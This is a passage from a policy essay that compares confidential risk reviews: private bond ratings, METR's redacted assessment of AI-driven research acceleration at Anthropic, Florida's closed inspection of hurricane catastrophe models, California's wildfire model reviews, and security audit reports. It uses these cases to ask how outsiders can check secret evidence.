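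The report was far from conclusive, because it covered only 109 securities and compared one opinion with another without checking which was closer to the outcome. The NAIC's analysts also had some stake in the answer, since distrust of private ratings would give their assessments a larger role. But withdrawing the report made it harder to judge how serious these problems were. A corrected version, or the original with the agencies' objections attached, would have been more useful to both sides.

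The Chicago study later estimated a gap of about three notches for better-rated bonds. This similar result gives the NAIC's figure some support but doesn't confirm it, because the two studies used different bonds and methods.

### What carries over to AI

In the bond market, the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effects of insurers' capital incentives, the choice of rater and the type of asset. These results therefore don't show that private AI assessments understate risk by the equivalent of three notches.

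The capital incentive seems especially important. Drexler and Polacek note that earlier studies found ratings more conservative when investors paid for them than when issuers did, presumably because investors wanted to know the risk. Here, investors paid and the ratings were still generous, since a high rating also reduced the capital they needed. The client's reasons for wanting a rating seem to have mattered more than its side of the deal. Similarly, an AI company has a reason to want an accurate private assessment when it is looking for faults before a release, and a lenient one when it needs a favourable result to get permission for the release, though both reports might be equally secret.

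Insurers can also choose who rates their bonds, which allows the rating shopping described earlier. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate public ratings, while KBRA, Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones issue most private ones. In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Egan-Jones about reports that roughly 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private credit investments. If the three firms that issue most private ratings are more lenient than the big three, or give their analysts heavier workloads, their ratings could be less accurate even if they published every one.

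Even public ratings don't mean the same thing for every type of asset. According to a Review of Finance summary, ratings were significantly too optimistic for structured finance, which includes asset-backed securities, and too pessimistic for municipal bonds. Private ratings are more common on complex and unusual debt, so some of their errors may occur because that debt is hard to rate. The researchers adjusted for the features they could observe, but an insurer knows more about a bond than the filings contain.

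A cleaner test would have the same agency rate similar bonds, with a coin toss deciding beforehand which ratings would be public. AI companies and their assessors could try something similar by tossing a coin before each assessment to decide whether to publish it. They could then compare the estimates in the two groups to learn whether the prospect of publication changes what assessors conclude. To learn which group was more accurate, they would also need outcomes to check the estimates against.

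AI also lacks anything like a bond's market price. Someone who buys a risky bond loses money if it defaults, so the price reflects that risk. An AI company's share price mostly reflects its expected profits. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who don't own the shares, and investors have little reason to price harm that the company will never pay for. Insurance against AI accidents might produce a better signal, but only about losses that the policy covers. A regulator that relied on an inflated private assessment of an AI system would therefore have no equivalent of the bond spread to check it against.

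Keeping proprietary risk assessments accurate would depend more on oversight of the assessors. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which considers private regulators for AI, uses the history of credit ratings to argue for such oversight. American authorities gave ratings legal force, for example by barring banks from buying bonds rated below BBB, but a 2006 law stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the agencies' methods. The paper warns that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards.

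The insurance reform also shows that a more precise rule can make this problem worse. The NAIC wanted capital charges to follow risk more closely, so it made them depend on finer differences between ratings, which made those differences more valuable to insurers. An AI regulator that based the length of a safety review on a private risk score would similarly give companies a reason to seek better scores without reducing risk, so it would need a way to check the scores first.

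## What outside experts can check after redaction

Researchers could test private credit ratings because insurers' filings recorded what later happened to the bonds. Nobody has a similar record for testing METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Outsiders can recalculate parts of its main benchmark figure, but they cannot check most of the explanation for it.

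### METR's access and Anthropic's cuts

Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff working for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. Anthropic gave METR much more than benchmark scores. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists data on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

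This access exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun Anthropic's tests on them. It could therefore check what the models' scores implied more easily than whether the scores were accurate.

A contract's redaction terms alone are a poor guide to how much evidence readers will lose. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review by Jurkovic and colleagues but cut nothing from it. For the acceleration assessment and the review of the automated-research section published alongside it, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, yet the assessment lost most of its best evidence. The difference probably arose because Jurkovic and colleagues discussed only Anthropic's written argument, while the acceleration assessment drew on the data behind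 that argument. METR also reported that redaction removed nothing important to the conclusions of its pilot study of four companies, except where the text noted otherwise.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa notes that METR reported this reason without endorsing it and that METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions but agreed that they made METR's work harder to check.

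METR's table of what it could and could not discuss and its notes in the text together describe every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which they couldn't if METR had left the evidence out without saying so. They still can't reanalyse the redacted evidence, because they have only a description of it.

### The benchmark figure

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The figure means that the company progressed 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, making about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

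The 95% confidence interval for this figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and how difficulty is spread across tasks, which the analyst must assume to put weak and strong models on one scale. Changing that assumption produced METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't distinguish a slight acceleration from a near tripling.

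The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. An Anthropic system card had put it at about 1.7, and Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. The internal models make it much harder to argue, as a sceptic could from released models alone, that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the later increase is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make Anthropic's own trend the better guide.

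Outsiders can study this question without Anthropic's help. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, tested whether progress since 2023 had followed a single straight line. On three of four measures, including its own index and METR's time horizons, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and another, two to three times less steep, for the rest. Several other accelerating curves fitted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate of growth either.

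Epoch AI's result suggests that a new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI isn't doing much of the research. This probably doesn't explain METR's result, though, because the first reasoning models came out in late 2024, during METR's baseline period.

METR also published evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. Fifteen days after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, they describe these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". Another team could check the results by running its own tests on the same models.

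Even a single published number can be useful. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. In one common economic model, multiplying one input by 8 multiplies output by 8 raised to the power of that input's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, output doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

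Kwa's conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. Readers can see that assumption and judge whether AI-written code is wordier or worse.

### Causes and bottlenecks

Outsiders are much less able to check the parts of the assessment that matter most for policy, which cover why Anthropic's progress has accelerated and whether it will accelerate further.

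METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall rate is 1.9, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, which gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. METR called the 80% figure a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

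Some evidence about causes survived redaction. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls said, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone with only these fragments could defend almost any estimate of AI's share, and the remark about hiring even counts against an estimate of 80%. METR could weigh the fragments against other evidence, some of which readers can't see.

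The claim about future progress is even harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. An economist who expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress soon can't tell whether METR considered that argument properly. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in messier work.

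### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August Risk Report is a rare case where outsiders learned how a company's private estimate differed from its public one. The public version described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Press coverage, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated this. The private version gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below a factor of two and described a higher figure as plausible.

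Since Anthropic also thought this estimate was probably too high, it must have considered a more than twofold speed-up less than 50% likely, but still a substantial possibility. A reader of the public version could reasonably have thought that Anthropic had ruled this out. The public sentence wasn't false, because it matched the company's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty about a doubling, to which Anthropic's policy attaches special importance.

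METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and, according to Brinsa, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone with both versions of the report could have made this comparison. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison and evidently chose not to, for which it deserves some credit. But readers learned about the gap in November, almost three months after the report came out.

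People still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's statement to investors in early November implies that it had not yet met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public one that Anthropic had met it.

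The baseline is part of the difficulty. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, while METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping by the end of that period, METR's baseline is too fast and its figure understates the change from the policy's baseline. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. The policy is also about overall progress, while METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks. An outsider can raise these objections from the public text, but would need Anthropic's older records to find out which matters most.

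### What changed after METR's review of the February report

In May 2026 METR published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The original version assessed the report Anthropic first gave METR. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and several of its complaints were about a survey of Anthropic's staff. The sample was too small, the answer options weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone with only the published summary would have had little chance of noticing that mistake.

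METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of that research itself. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this was probably happening.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though mostly for reasons that weren't in the report. After Anthropic released the model, METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate, but it would have left out that METR thought the company's argument was inadequate.

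The second version covers revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR recommends reading the first version instead, because it describes the report as METR first received it. Each version has an appendix explaining how the two differ. If METR had published only the second version, and Anthropic had quietly corrected its survey summary, few people would have known about the mistake, and readers would have had less reason to be careful with the company's next survey.

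METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its internal evidence out of the report. METR could get a survey summary corrected through the review, but the review didn't let anyone else read the responses.

METR had more material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Even so, METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. A private reviewer is probably much better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate omissions, since the company chooses most of what the reviewer sees.

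### How far to move on a verdict

A reader who can't see the evidence can still learn something from an outside expert's verdict. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. The reader also thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. METR's report of a doubling is therefore four times as likely if the doubling happened as if it didn't. The reader should multiply the odds by four, which gives 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

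METR's hidden data might, for example, be strong enough to justify an estimate of 80%, or so weak that a reader who saw it would have stayed at 20%. If these possibilities seem equally likely, 50% is the right average, but it is 30 percentage points away from the estimate the data would support in either case.

A second verdict in favour of the claim, also four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 80% (odds of 4 to 1), provided it is independent of the first. If it only repeats a conclusion drawn from the same hidden data, the estimate should stay at 50%.

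This mistake is easy to make because one assessment can produce many verdicts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out METR's "likely" and its restriction to well-specified tasks. The story gave anyone who had already read METR's conclusion no reason to become more confident in it. Cotra's post added an argument about the policy threshold, but no new measurement of Anthropic's pace.

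Agreement from people inside Anthropic is harder to weigh. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and White told Byrne's committee that the company broadly agreed with them. Anthropic's leaders know the hidden data, so they aren't just repeating METR. But METR got that data from Anthropic, so any error in the company's records could have misled both METR and Anthropic's leaders.

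A second expert who studies the same records adds some evidence, but less than an independent source would. Suppose the records point to the right answer 90% of the time, and an expert interprets them correctly 87.5% of the time. One expert's verdict is then right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. If a second expert studies the same records separately and agrees, the reader's 50% rises to about 66%, compared with 80% if the second verdict came from an equally reliable independent source. The second expert may catch the first one's mistakes in interpretation, but neither can correct the records. Even if a thousand experts studied the records and agreed, the reader could not go above about 69%.

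If the British committee obtained the confidential copy that Byrne has requested, its advisers could check METR's reasoning about bottlenecks. That would be valuable, but they would still depend on what Anthropic had given METR.

How much a report changes a reader's view also depends on what the reader has already heard. Mowshowitz made only minor updates after METR's report, because AI companies had already been reporting large speed-ups. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more at the company. Since METR worked from Anthropic's data, a reader who had already believed the company should have updated less than one who had ignored it.

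The tests by Kinniment and colleagues are more independent because they don't rely on Anthropic's records, although METR ran them too. A review of another company's records by a different assessor would be even better, at least for finding out whether AI is speeding up research across the industry.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a policy research centre's report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, found that experts who disagree about automated AI research also make different assumptions about how such research works. New data might therefore not resolve their disagreement, though the report still recommended better access to indicators of progress. Two experts who read METR's full assessment could still disagree about whether a bottleneck was coming, but they could at least work out which assumption divided them.

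## How catastrophe models are inspected without being published

For thirty years, Florida has sent experts to inspect secret risk models. Home insurers there use this private software to justify the part of their prices that covers hurricanes, and the firms that write it don't want competitors to copy it. A state commission examines each model in confidence, makes every firm publish the same set of results, and votes in public on whether insurers may use the model.

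### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A hurricane model begins with a catalogue of simulated storms, each with a track, a strength and a probability. For each storm, the model estimates the hazard at each insured building, mainly the wind speed. Damage functions then convert the wind speed into the share of the building's value that the storm would destroy, depending on features such as the shape and age of the roof. Finally, the model applies the terms of the insurance policy. If a storm does $40,000 of damage to a $400,000 house with a 2% deductible, the owner pays the first $8,000 and the insurer pays $32,000.

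Insurers mostly want two numbers from a catastrophe model. Suppose the model simulates 50,000 years of storms. The average annual loss is the total loss divided by 50,000, and insurers start from it when setting premiums. If an insurer ranks the years from most to least expensive, the loss in the 500th year is the one it has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. This number helps it decide how much capital and reinsurance it needs. Many people call it the 1-in-100-year loss, which can be misleading, because an insurer whose portfolio never changed would have a 26% chance of exceeding it at least once in 30 years.

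Vendors usually keep their code and detailed damage functions secret. Florida's official forms allow them to withhold detailed figures on how features such as storm shutters reduce damage, and a set of tests of whether losses vary sensibly with risk. Vendors may also withhold a comparison of a model's estimated losses with real claims from Citizens, the state-backed insurer. That comparison would be especially useful to outsiders judging the model's accuracy, although a separate public form covers other comparisons with past losses.

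### Florida's commission

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and cost insurers far more than their past claims had led them to expect. Insurers increasingly turned to simulation models, and actuaries disagreed about how far to trust them. In 1995 the legislature created a commission to settle such disputes. Its twelve seats are for officials, actuaries and academics, including the state's insurance consumer advocate. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the current process:

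1. The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. They fall into six groups, covering general matters such as staff qualifications, meteorology, statistics, damage, insurance calculations and software. The latest version, from October 2025, includes standards on vendors' own use of AI.
2. Each vendor explains how its model meets every standard and fills in the same forms as its competitors. If part of the explanation is a trade secret, the vendor describes it in general terms and shows the details later. For the current round, submissions were due at the start of November 2026.
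3. The commission lists any gaps in the documents and sets a deadline for filling them. If the vendor misses the deadline, the review ends.
4. A professional team of specialists inspects the model at the vendor's offices. If the team finds a fault, it can react to the vendor's proposed correction but can't tell the vendor how to fix the model.
5. Commission members discuss the trade secrets with the vendor in a closed session. The law requires a recording, which stays confidential, and the commission can't make any decisions there.
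6. The commission votes in public by roll call, with at least one vote for each group of standards.

By law, insurers must support the hurricane part of a rate filing with methods or models that the commission has accepted, and they can't adjust an accepted model to get a more convenient result.

The sessions are closed because vendors refused to discuss trade secrets in public meetings, where competitors could attend or read the transcript. They were willing to reveal everything if it stayed confidential and under their control. In 2005 the legislature exempted these secrets from the state's open-records and open-meetings laws. Anyone who leaks them can be sued and, in some cases, charged with a felony.

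Much of the rest is public. The commission posts each accepted vendor's final submission on its website, including expected losses by ZIP code, storm frequencies and the model's estimated losses for rare years. Outsiders can therefore compare two vendors' results without knowing how either produced them. Anyone can also request the original submission and see what the vendor later corrected.

If the commission wants public documentation on some point, it also has to add the question to its forms and put it to every vendor. This way, no firm has to reveal more than its competitors just because it was asked a difficult question. The same rule would partly address an AI company's complaint that publishing evidence helps its rivals, since the rivals would have to publish theirs too.

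The commission's legal task is to judge whether models are "accurate or reliable", but the law doesn't define those words. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and notes that this can't mean exact agreement with known facts. One standard requires vendors to reproduce known hurricane losses, but a model can be accepted and still be badly wrong about the next decade.

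### What the reviews have caught

Vendors can't pass just by claiming secrecy. In the 2023 round, CoreLogic (now Cotality) answered several questions by referring to its damage functions, and the commission ruled those answers insufficient (*CoreLogic Professional Team Report*, 2023). The commission also noted that Applied Research Associates hadn't given even a general description of its trade secrets (*ARA Professional Team Report*, 2023).

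Other gaps were in the evidence. Karen Clark & Company had left out statistics on how well its model's yearly number of hurricane landfalls fitted the historical record, but later supplied them. The firm also submitted revised loss tables, which the professional team checked in a follow-up review before confirming that the model met every standard (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2023). Verisk hadn't justified the age of its code and data. The commission's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2023) shows that the team visited in March and returned in November.

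Most of these were documentation faults, which is how the commission defines a deficiency. It is harder to tell how often the commission rejects unsound models, because its published overview lists only accepted models and a vendor that disagrees with the professional team can withdraw before the vote. Applied Research Associates, for example, is listed for every set of standards from 1999 to 2021 but not for 2023, and the overview doesn't include a reason.

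### The public model

Florida also funds its own hurricane model. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation (2006) explained that the legislature approved the money in 2001 so that regulators, consumers and insurers could see how different assumptions about hurricanes would affect insurance rates. State law provides for loss data to help build and update the model (Florida Statutes, *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*). The office's *Florida Public Hurricane Model Data Now Available Online* (2006) put the model's cost at less than half the reported cost of private models.

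The public model has to meet the same standards as the private ones. In May 2025 the professional team spent three days inspecting it at Florida International University, according to the commission's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025). The model's main advantage is that the regulator can use it to check an insurer's rate filing without depending on a vendor. If an insurer's private model gives a much higher loss, the regulator knows to ask why. But the public model is also an estimate, so the difference doesn't prove that the private model is wrong.

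### How far accepted models disagree

Models that pass the same inspection can still give very different results. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state-run reinsurer for home insurers, sets its prices by combining six accepted models: the public model and five private ones. Its *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) puts the average annual loss on the homes and other residential property the fund covers at $4.8 billion.

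The fund combines the models' estimates by ranking the models from lowest to highest expected loss and weighting them 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which limits the influence of the most extreme models. With these weights, there is a 1% chance each year that a single storm causes more than $67.8 billion in losses. With equal weights the figure is $75.5 billion, or 11% more, which suggests that the models nearer the ends of the ranking, taken together, give higher loss estimates for rare storms than the middle two do. The fund chose its usual weights to estimate losses up to about $31 billion, where its cover ends, so neither figure is a firm estimate of losses from a rare disaster.

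The fund doesn't publish each model's result because the vendors consider those results confidential. Homeowners who ultimately pay for the fund's cover can therefore see the combined estimate but not how much the individual results differ.

Texas publishes the disagreement. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association insures coastal property worth about $152 billion. For its *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026), four vendors' models calculated losses from hurricanes and severe thunderstorms on the same portfolio, as it stood in November 2025. With long-term average storm frequencies, the results were:

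| Model | Average annual loss | Loss with a 2% chance of being exceeded in a year | Loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verisk | $465 million | $4.65 billion | $7.75 billion |
| RMS | $374 million | $3.86 billion | $6.33 billion |
| Impact Forecasting | $323 million | $3.35 billion | $5.39 billion |
| Cotality | $296 million | $3.24 billion | $5.40 billion |

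Verisk's average is 57% higher than Cotality's. Texas law requires the association to have enough funding to cover a level of annual losses that has a 2% chance of being exceeded. That takes $1.4 billion more by Verisk's estimate than by Cotality's. Florida's commission has accepted hurricane models from all four vendors, but its acceptance doesn't cover Texas or thunderstorms, so some of the spread may come from parts it never inspected.

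Model updates can also move estimates in opposite directions. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the insured value of the Texas portfolio grew by 12%. Impact Forecasting used the same version of its model in both years, and its estimate of average annual loss rose by 9%, which is roughly the effect of the larger portfolio. Verisk and Cotality both used new versions. Verisk's estimate rose by 20%, while Cotality's barely changed. If the larger portfolio affected all three models similarly, Verisk's update raised the estimated risk by about 10% and Cotality's lowered it by about 8%.

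The Texas figures come with pages of warnings but don't reveal any vendor's code. They suggest that vendors can tolerate publication of their results for a real portfolio, and that Florida could probably be more open about its own.

### RMS's five-year hurricane rates

Agreement between vendors doesn't prove that their models are accurate either. Hurricane models used to rely mainly on storm frequencies averaged over about a century. In 2006, after two very destructive seasons, the three main vendors all introduced "near-term" models that estimated storm frequency over about five years (Society of Actuaries, 2009). The best known came from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's.

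RMS gathered four hurricane scientists in October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina. It used expert elicitation, a structured way of combining specialists' judgements when the data can't settle a question. Geologists often use the method for earthquakes, but it was rare in meteorology. The work took four hours, according to a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation discussed in *The $82 Billion Prediction* (Pielke, 2010). The panel's answers implied 20% to 35% more hurricane activity along the US coast than the long-term average, depending on the strength of the storms.

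RMS built this into its model and announced in March 2006 that expected losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast would rise by 40% (Insurance Journal, *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent*, 2006). Losses can rise by a larger percentage than the number of storms if the strongest storms increase most. RMS held a second elicitation that October, in which seven scientists considered a range of statistical models. RMS again projected losses 40% above those based on long-term hurricane frequencies across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, and 25% to 30% above them further north (Claims Journal, *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011*, 2006).

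The public argument began after a quiet 2006 hurricane season. Insurance & Technology reported that Florida's governor, Charlie Crist, had accused RMS of "apparent misrepresentations", and a researcher called the model's assumptions unscientific. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a Herald-Tribune investigation, estimated that the new rates were worth $82 billion to the reinsurance industry.

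Some of the scientists had doubts by then. Kerry Emanuel told the newspaper that with later knowledge he would have been "even more skeptical", and questioned whether anyone could credibly predict major hurricanes five years ahead. James Elsner had tried to add a question about where the storms would go. Thomas Knutson, another of the four, stood by the 2005 assessment. Pielke concluded that apparently none of them had known how RMS would use their answers. If so, the most important secret was the purpose of the exercise, because experts who knew that billions of dollars depended on a number might have insisted on a wider range.

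The Florida commission had little power to stop this. It accepted RMS models under every set of standards from 2005 to 2009, but each acceptance covered only the version it reviewed, so it hadn't endorsed the five-year rates. Its findings govern what home insurers can use in their filings with the state, not what reinsurers charge them, so an estimate it hadn't approved for pricing homeowners' policies could still raise the cost of the reinsurance behind them.

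Actual hurricanes provide a rough check. The United States averages about 1.7 hurricane landfalls a year, so the long-term rate implied eight or nine between 2006 and 2010. A rate 30% higher, which is within the panel's range, implied eleven. There were four, none of them major and none in Florida. If landfalls are independent, four landfalls are about four times as likely at the long-term rate as at the higher one. A reader who had considered the two rates equally plausible should then have been about 80% confident in the long-term rate.

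This isn't conclusive, because the period was unusually quiet by either standard. Even at the long-term rate, there was only about a 7% chance of four or fewer. Elsner's question mattered in 2010, when the Atlantic produced twelve hurricanes but none struck the US mainland at hurricane strength. Inspecting RMS's software in 2006 could not have settled whether the five-year rates were right, but it could have shown how much of the increase in losses came from the judgement of four people.

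Near-term rates are still in use, but their effect is smaller. In the Texas comparison, they raise RMS's estimate of average annual loss by about 10%. The effect on hurricane losses alone is probably larger, because the estimate also includes thunderstorm losses. The association bases its residential rates only on the long-term frequencies (Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, 2026).

### California's closed review of wildfire models

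California began inspecting private wildfire models much more recently. It was the last state to let insurers base rates on forward-looking catastrophe models instead of past losses, according to LAist. Under rules adopted in December 2024, the state's model advisor leads a review of each model before insurers can use it in rate filings. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

The first review, of Verisk's model, took six months and ended on 24 July 2025 (Insurance Journal, *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model*, 2025). The California Department of Insurance (2025) later announced that it had also finished reviewing models from Karen Clark & Company and Moody's, and called its process "focused, transparent, and efficient".

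Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that often challenges insurers' rates, disagrees. Before the state adopted the rules, Consumer Watchdog (2024) called the plan an "NDA-protected pseudo review". Its main legal argument is that Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, entitles the public to examine everything that goes into an insurer's prices. After the Moody's review, the group complained in *Broken Promise* that vendors wouldn't have to give regulators or the public access to their models.

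These are separate objections. Better inspection could resolve the complaint about regulators' access. Florida's professional team examines the model at the vendor's offices, and if California's regulators can't do the same, their review is weaker. But even the most thorough confidential review can't satisfy a rule that the public may see everything.

The department let Consumer Watchdog take part in the Verisk review, as Wittasek recounts in *The First PRID*. This gave a critic some access, but participants bound by a non-disclosure agreement can't show the public the proprietary evidence behind their objections. California is also considering a public wildfire model, which would let outsiders test assumptions without a vendor's permission.

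### What an inspection panel for AI would need

A confidential panel could read the evidence that AI companies redact, find gaps and errors, and make every developer answer the same questions, much as Florida's panel does for hurricane models. It would be much less likely to make developers' risk estimates agree, since the hurricane models that Florida accepts still produce different estimates.

The panel would need standard outputs, so each developer could run the same tests under the same conditions and publish the scores, much as bank supervisors ask banks to run their models on a common portfolio. Unlike Florida's forms, the test questions would have to stay secret, so the panel could hold them.

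It would also need skilled staff, and even Florida struggles with this. In November 2025 five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. The state's chief financial officer appoints all five. The professional team still had eleven specialists, so the technical inspections could continue, but fewer experts were available to question and vote on the team's conclusions. An AI panel would also have to hire from the same small pool of people as the companies it inspected.

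Florida's vendors cooperate largely because insurers can't use a model in rate filings without the commission's approval. The assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can criticise a company's evidence, but they can't stop it from releasing a model. An AI panel with that power would have to work much faster than the Florida commission, which adopted its current standards in October 2025 and plans to vote on models between May and July 2027. Anthropic, by contrast, published system cards for two models within three weeks in 2026. A panel would probably have to approve a developer's methods in advance and then check new models against them.

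Loss data would be the hardest thing to supply. Florida's reviewers can compare a model with claims from past hurricanes, though those claims leave plenty of room for disagreement. An AI panel could compare a developer's estimates only with smaller accidents. Its approval could show that the developer had used agreed methods correctly, but not that the developer's estimate of catastrophic risk was accurate.

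## What security consultants' clients keep confidential

After a cyberattack, the victim's lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report, because customers who sue the company might be able to obtain it. Fear of disclosure therefore affects what computer security experts record as well as who gets to read it, and a confidential inspection panel would not see findings that were never written down.

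### Tests, letters, audits and investigations

Security firms sell four main kinds of assessment:

| Product | Contents | Usual readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penetration-test report | The flaws testers found, how they exploited them and how to fix them | The client's managers and security staff |
| Summary letter | The tester's name, the dates, the broad scope and sometimes a count of serious flaws | Customers and insurers who ask for it |
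| SOC 2 report | An auditor's opinion on the client's security controls | Customers, usually under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Breach investigation | How attackers got in, what they took and which defences failed | The client's lawyers and the people they choose |

A summary letter lets a customer confirm that a test took place, but not judge how thorough it was. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. A thorough manual test would find the flaw 80% of the time, and a mostly automated one 30% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17% after the thorough test, but only to about 41% after the automated one. In either case, the tester can truthfully write that they found no serious flaws. If customers can't tell the two letters apart, the client has less reason to pay for the better test.

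A SOC 2 report contains more detail, but most outsiders learn only that it exists. SOC 2 is a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, under which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and sometimes over related matters such as privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and lists the auditor's tests and results.

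METR, for example, mentions its SOC 2 Type I certification in a single line of a security update. Readers learn more about METR's weak points from the update's description of two attacks. In March 2026, thieves stole a key to METR's account for public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither attack reached sensitive information.

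Customers can also buy a security score from a firm that scans a company's internet-facing systems. These scores don't depend on the company's confidential reports, but two firms can score the same company very differently. Suppose a company earns 90 out of 100 for keeping its software up to date and 40 for its email security. A firm that weights software at 70% and email at 30% would score it 75, while a firm that reverses those weights would score it 55. Firms may also disagree about which servers belong to the company. If they keep their methods secret, a buyer can't tell whether they disagree about the facts or only about the weights.

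### How legal privilege shapes an investigation

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how confidentiality affects this work. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers. They did not record the interviews, because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or lead them to withdraw, but one researcher took notes at every interview. They later sent their findings to the participants and made minor changes based on the replies. Such interviews are better at showing how a practice works than how common it is.

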